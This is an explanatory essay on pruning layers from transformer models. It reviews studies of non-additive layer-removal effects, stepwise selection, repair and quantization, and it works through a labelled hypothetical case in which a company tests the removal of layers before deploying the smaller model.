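Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, tested whether the effects of removing layers add up in four language models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They divided the layers into groups of two and tested the removal of every set of up to six groups (four in the largest model), which produced about 53,000 reduced models. For most groups, removing two nearby ones raised the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. This excess shrank with the distance between the groups and was close to zero beyond about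 ten layers. In Qwen3-1.7B, the typical error from adding up the separate effects was 21% of the loss increase for two groups and 50% for six.

Removing any one of a few critical groups, however, more than doubled perplexity. Removing two raised it by much less than the sum of their individual effects, because the first removal had already broken the model. This is another reason not to treat a sub-additive effect as redundancy.

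Su and colleagues also tested several explanations for the extra damage. It remained when they replaced each removed group with its average contribution, so unfamiliar inputs to later layers can't be the main cause. In Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1-8B, removing groups together did more damage when their contributions had a higher CKA, even after accounting for distance. The relationship was weak in Qwen3-14B and absent in Gemma. So in some models, a close resemblance between two layers is a reason to avoid removing both.

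Testing every pair of layers isn't enough either, because it would miss the joint computation that Kim and Lim measured across six consecutive layers of Pythia-410M. That computation grew during training from about 2% to 98% of the size of the last layer's whole contribution.

The usual remedy is to remove one component, retest all the others, and repeat. The components' importance rankings can change a lot between steps. When Hinostroza and colleagues pruned Mistral this way, testing it on math exercises, layer 17 went from moderately to highly important after they removed some later layers. Layer 31 became less important once layer 23 was gone, perhaps because it had been correcting layer 23's harmful effect. A single removal can therefore make a list of dispensable layers wrong, either because it includes layers that now matter or because it omits layers that no longer do.

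By retesting after each removal, Su and colleagues found the best possible set in 13 of the 20 cases they could check exhaustively. In contrast, simultaneously removing the four groups that did the least harm when removed alone gave a perplexity 33% above the best possible in Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it in Gemma. Stepwise removal can still miss the best set because it never restores a component that it removed too early.

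*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* found less support for stepwise search. It compared seven ways of choosing layers, and elaborate searches usually gained little over choosing all the layers at once. For nine layers of Llama 3.1-8B, the stepwise choice gave slightly better perplexity than the all-at-once choice on the web text used for choosing (21.7 against 22.7), but much worse perplexity on passages from novels (93.3 against 41.0). Retesting at each step therefore protects only the performance being tested. The disagreement is about how to find a good set of layers, and either method still requires testing the whole set together. *EvoPress* (2024) had already reported compressed models that performed worse overall despite a lower sum of per-layer errors.

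The best layers to remove also depend on how the model is repaired afterward. Su and colleagues tested a repair that needs no further training: it fits a matrix to imitate a run of removed layers and merges that matrix into the layer before the run. Without the repair, the best sets of four or more groups were always split into two or three runs. With it, the best set was a single block or a block plus one more run, because one matrix could replace a whole block's joint effect. When they removed the layers chosen for use with the repair but didn't apply it, perplexity was about four times as high. A team should therefore retest with the same repair it plans to deploy.

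Retraining between steps can help too, though not always. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) cites a comparison on image models and a small language model. In that comparison, removing weights all at once worked better at low pruning ratios, and gradual removal worked better at high ones. With a fixed amount of retraining, the two methods were about equal when 80% of the weights were removed.

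### When the costs of deletions add up

In some models, engineers can estimate the combined harm of several deletions with little error by adding up the harm each does alone. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, a study from September 2026, examined three models that work out camera positions and the 3D shape of a scene from a set of photographs. The part studied has 36 or 48 layers, depending on the model. The researchers tested deleting every possible run of consecutive layers, 3,018 deletions in total, and found that deletions did little harm in a broad region early in the model and a narrower one near the end.

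They then checked whether deleting a run A changes the cost of deleting another run B. If D(B) is the damage from deleting B in the intact model and D(B | A) is the further damage from deleting it after A, then

D(A and B) = D(A) + D(B | A).

The damage from deleting A and B adds up when D(B | A), the damage from deleting B after A is gone, is close to D(B), the damage from deleting B alone. Damage is the average of seven error measures, each scaled so that the largest change from deleting any single run is 1.

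| Early run deleted first | Average difference between D(B \| A) and D(B) | Correlation between them |
|---|---|---|
| Short, well inside the early region | 0.02–0.05 | at least 0.97 |
| Long, reaching the edge of the region | 0.12–0.17 | as low as 0.87 |

After the longer deletions, removing parts of the late region did more damage. The researchers tried only one short and one long run per model, so the study doesn't show exactly where adding up the damage from individual removals stops working.

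These results are compatible with the strong interactions that Su and colleagues found between neighboring layers. The VGGT researchers deleted each run as a whole, so D(A) already includes the interactions inside it. They added D values only across separate runs, and the two removable regions are some distance apart.

Testing every way to delete one or two runs of layers from a 48-layer model would take 213,052 tests, but estimating the damage by adding up the results for single runs takes only 1,176. The estimate is less suitable for approving a removal, because an error of 0.05 could exceed a strict margin. The researchers did test their final models, after adding a linear correction. One lost 18 of its 48 layers, and its average error in camera position rose only from 0.31 to 0.33 meters. Another lost just 10, but its error rose 24%, from 0.90 to 1.12 meters. The researchers describe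 the reduced models as comparable to the originals, but an increase that large might matter to someone steering a robot.

### A hypothetical case, from a merge to a decision

In this hypothetical case with invented numbers, a utility company uses a 36-layer language model to answer customers' billing questions. It wants a faster model and decides in advance to accept a loss of up to one accuracy point overall and three points on questions that need a calculation.

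An analyst reports that features merge at layer 20. The directions for "refund" and "credit note" have a cosine similarity of 0.31 before the layer and 0.95 after it, and an SAE trained from another seed gives the same result. This evidence justifies testing the layer.

In the single-ablation test, the team deletes layer 20 from a copy of the model and asks the copy 10,000 multiple-choice questions about the company's prices. The intact model gets 82.0% right. After the deletion, 260 answers change from right to wrong and 230 from wrong to right, a change in accuracy of −0.3 points with a 90% interval of −0.7 to +0.1. Deleting only layer 21 lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, and deleting only layer 27 lowers it by 0.2. Both layers have low cosine scores, and both also pass.

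In the joint ablation, deleting layers 20, 21 and 27 lowers accuracy by 6.2 points, although the drops from deleting each alone add up to only 0.9. Deleting just layers 20 and 21 lowers it by 5.6 points, so most of the damage comes from losing both of those, perhaps because each can partly replace the other. The team keeps layer 21 and tries deleting layer 30 instead, which lowers accuracy by 0.1 points on its own. Deleting layers 20, 27 and 30 together makes 310 correct answers wrong and 260 wrong answers correct, a change of −0.5 points (−0.9 to −0.1), so this set passes.

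As a matched control, the team deletes eight other layers of similar depth that don't merge features, one at a time. Each deletion lowers the score by between 0.1 and 0.8 points, with an average of 0.4. Deleting layer 20 lowers it by 0.3 points, which is ordinary, so there is no sign that the merge helped to identify a dispensable layer. The plan can continue because it depends on the joint ablation and not on the merge.

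**Task tests.** The team now has the models write answers to 4,000 real questions from customers.

| Questions | Intact | Without layers 20, 27 and 30 | Without layers 20 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 that need a calculation | 65.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| 3,200 others | 78.0% | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| All 4,000 | 75.4% | 71.6% | 75.2% |

The set of layers that passed the joint ablation now fails badly, because the multiple-choice questions had required almost no calculation. The team restores the layers one at a time, and layer 27 fixes the problem.

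The team used these 4,000 questions to choose between models, so it collects 6,000 new ones to test the final removal. Deleting layers 20 and 30 makes 279 correct answers wrong and 261 wrong answers correct, which changes accuracy by −0.3 points (−0.9 to +0.3). On the 1,200 new questions that need a calculation, the change is −0.5 points (−2.1 to +1.1). Both results are within the margins. The company deploys the 34-layer model without recovery training, which saves just over 5% of the time spent in the layers, and keeps the original weights.

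### What removing a backup costs

A reduced model can pass every test and still be less robust to later changes. Suppose that either of two components can supply an answer, and that each fails on 0.1% of inputs, independently of the other. Removing one raises the failure rate from 0.0001% to 0.1%, which is well within a one-point margin. If an engineer then quantizes the model, storing its weights with less precision, and each component now fails on 10% of inputs, the full model fails on 1% of inputs and the reduced model on 10%. Real failures probably overlap more, which would make the difference smaller.

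Pruning by single ablation is likely to remove backups early. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found the eight known backup heads near the bottom of a ranking by single ablation, so they would be among the first removed. Later editing or removing the main name movers would do much more damage than the same change does to the original model.

There is little direct evidence on how pruning affects self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing half of the eligible heads from models of several sizes and measuring how much the remaining parts' response improved the output. When the removed heads included many of the most important retrieval heads, the models still repaired some of the damage, but larger models repaired less. When random heads were removed, average repair was around zero. Pruning may have removed the backups, but the random sets probably also contained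 fewer important heads, leaving less damage to repair.

Quantization often follows pruning, and pruned models sometimes tolerate it well. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, storing DINOv2's weights in 4 bits changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points, whether or not the model had already lost layers. DINOv3 behaved differently, so each model needs its own test. The order of the two edits can also matter. In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, removing six layers from Llama 2-7B and then quantizing it gave a perplexity of 19.8 on one text dataset, compared with 18.6 when quantization came first. The paper's explanation is that choosing which layers to remove after quantization suits the choice to the model that will run.

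To check for lost robustness, an engineer can make the same planned edit to the intact and reduced models and compare their losses. If future edits are unknown, deleting the same few random heads from both models gives a rough measure. If the reduced model declines faster, that would suggest it has lost some backups.

### How much evidence is enough?

Many engineers would say that only the final test matters, whether or not anyone understands the removed layers. Results on recovery training support this view. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B's layers and fine-tuned the model, choosing the layers at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully. On a scale where guessing scores 0, the model scored 60.5 when layers were selected by accuracy and 59.6 when they were selected by cosine similarity. The choice mattered much more with half the layers removed,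 when the model scored 42.2 with selection by accuracy, 31.2 with cosine similarity and 20.5 with random removal. The researchers picked the best stage of training using the test data, so all these scores may be slightly too high.

The final test still has to measure the abilities that matter. Su and colleagues removed eight layers from Llama 3.1-8B in two ways and gave both versions the same kind of repair. The version pruned to do well on Wikipedia text had a perplexity of 22.6 but scored 27.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The version pruned by cosine score had a worse perplexity, 39.4, but scored 67.1%. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) similarly warns about using other scores to judge how well a pruned model generates text.

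Faumi (2026) argues in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* that output tests can miss internal damage. Removing 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons left all 26 heads of the name circuit in place, but the name movers began to favor the wrong name. Accuracy on the name task fell to 17.7%, well below chance, yet perplexity was better than after removing random heads. I think this is mainly an argument against relying on perplexity, because a simple test of the name task reveals the failure. Examining the circuit is still useful for finding failures that nobody thought to test for.

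If an engineer can undo a speed-up in minutes, a good final test is usually enough. The hypothetical company could have skipped the single ablations and still rejected the three-layer set, though it might have spent longer finding a better one. But it should run the final test on fresh questions and watch for complaints after the change.

A scientific claim that layer 12 is redundant because layer 13 can replace it needs evidence that layer 13 does so. This takes joint ablations, matched controls and more than one replacement value for the ablated activations. A general claim about an architecture also needs several trained models. The researcher doesn't need to test the model on customers' questions, and a successful product wouldn't prove that layer 13 replaces layer 12.

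The standard should be highest when someone plans to delete the original model and use the reduced one where mistakes can injure people. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which scans a doctor reads first. The final test should have a separate margin for each dangerous condition, including rare ones, and enough cases to detect a loss that large. The hospital should repeat the test after every planned edit, ask a team that didn't build the reduced model to check the results, and run both models side by side before switching. Storing the original weights costs little and lets the hospital reverse the change, but it can't undo harm to patients whose scans the reduced model ranked too low.
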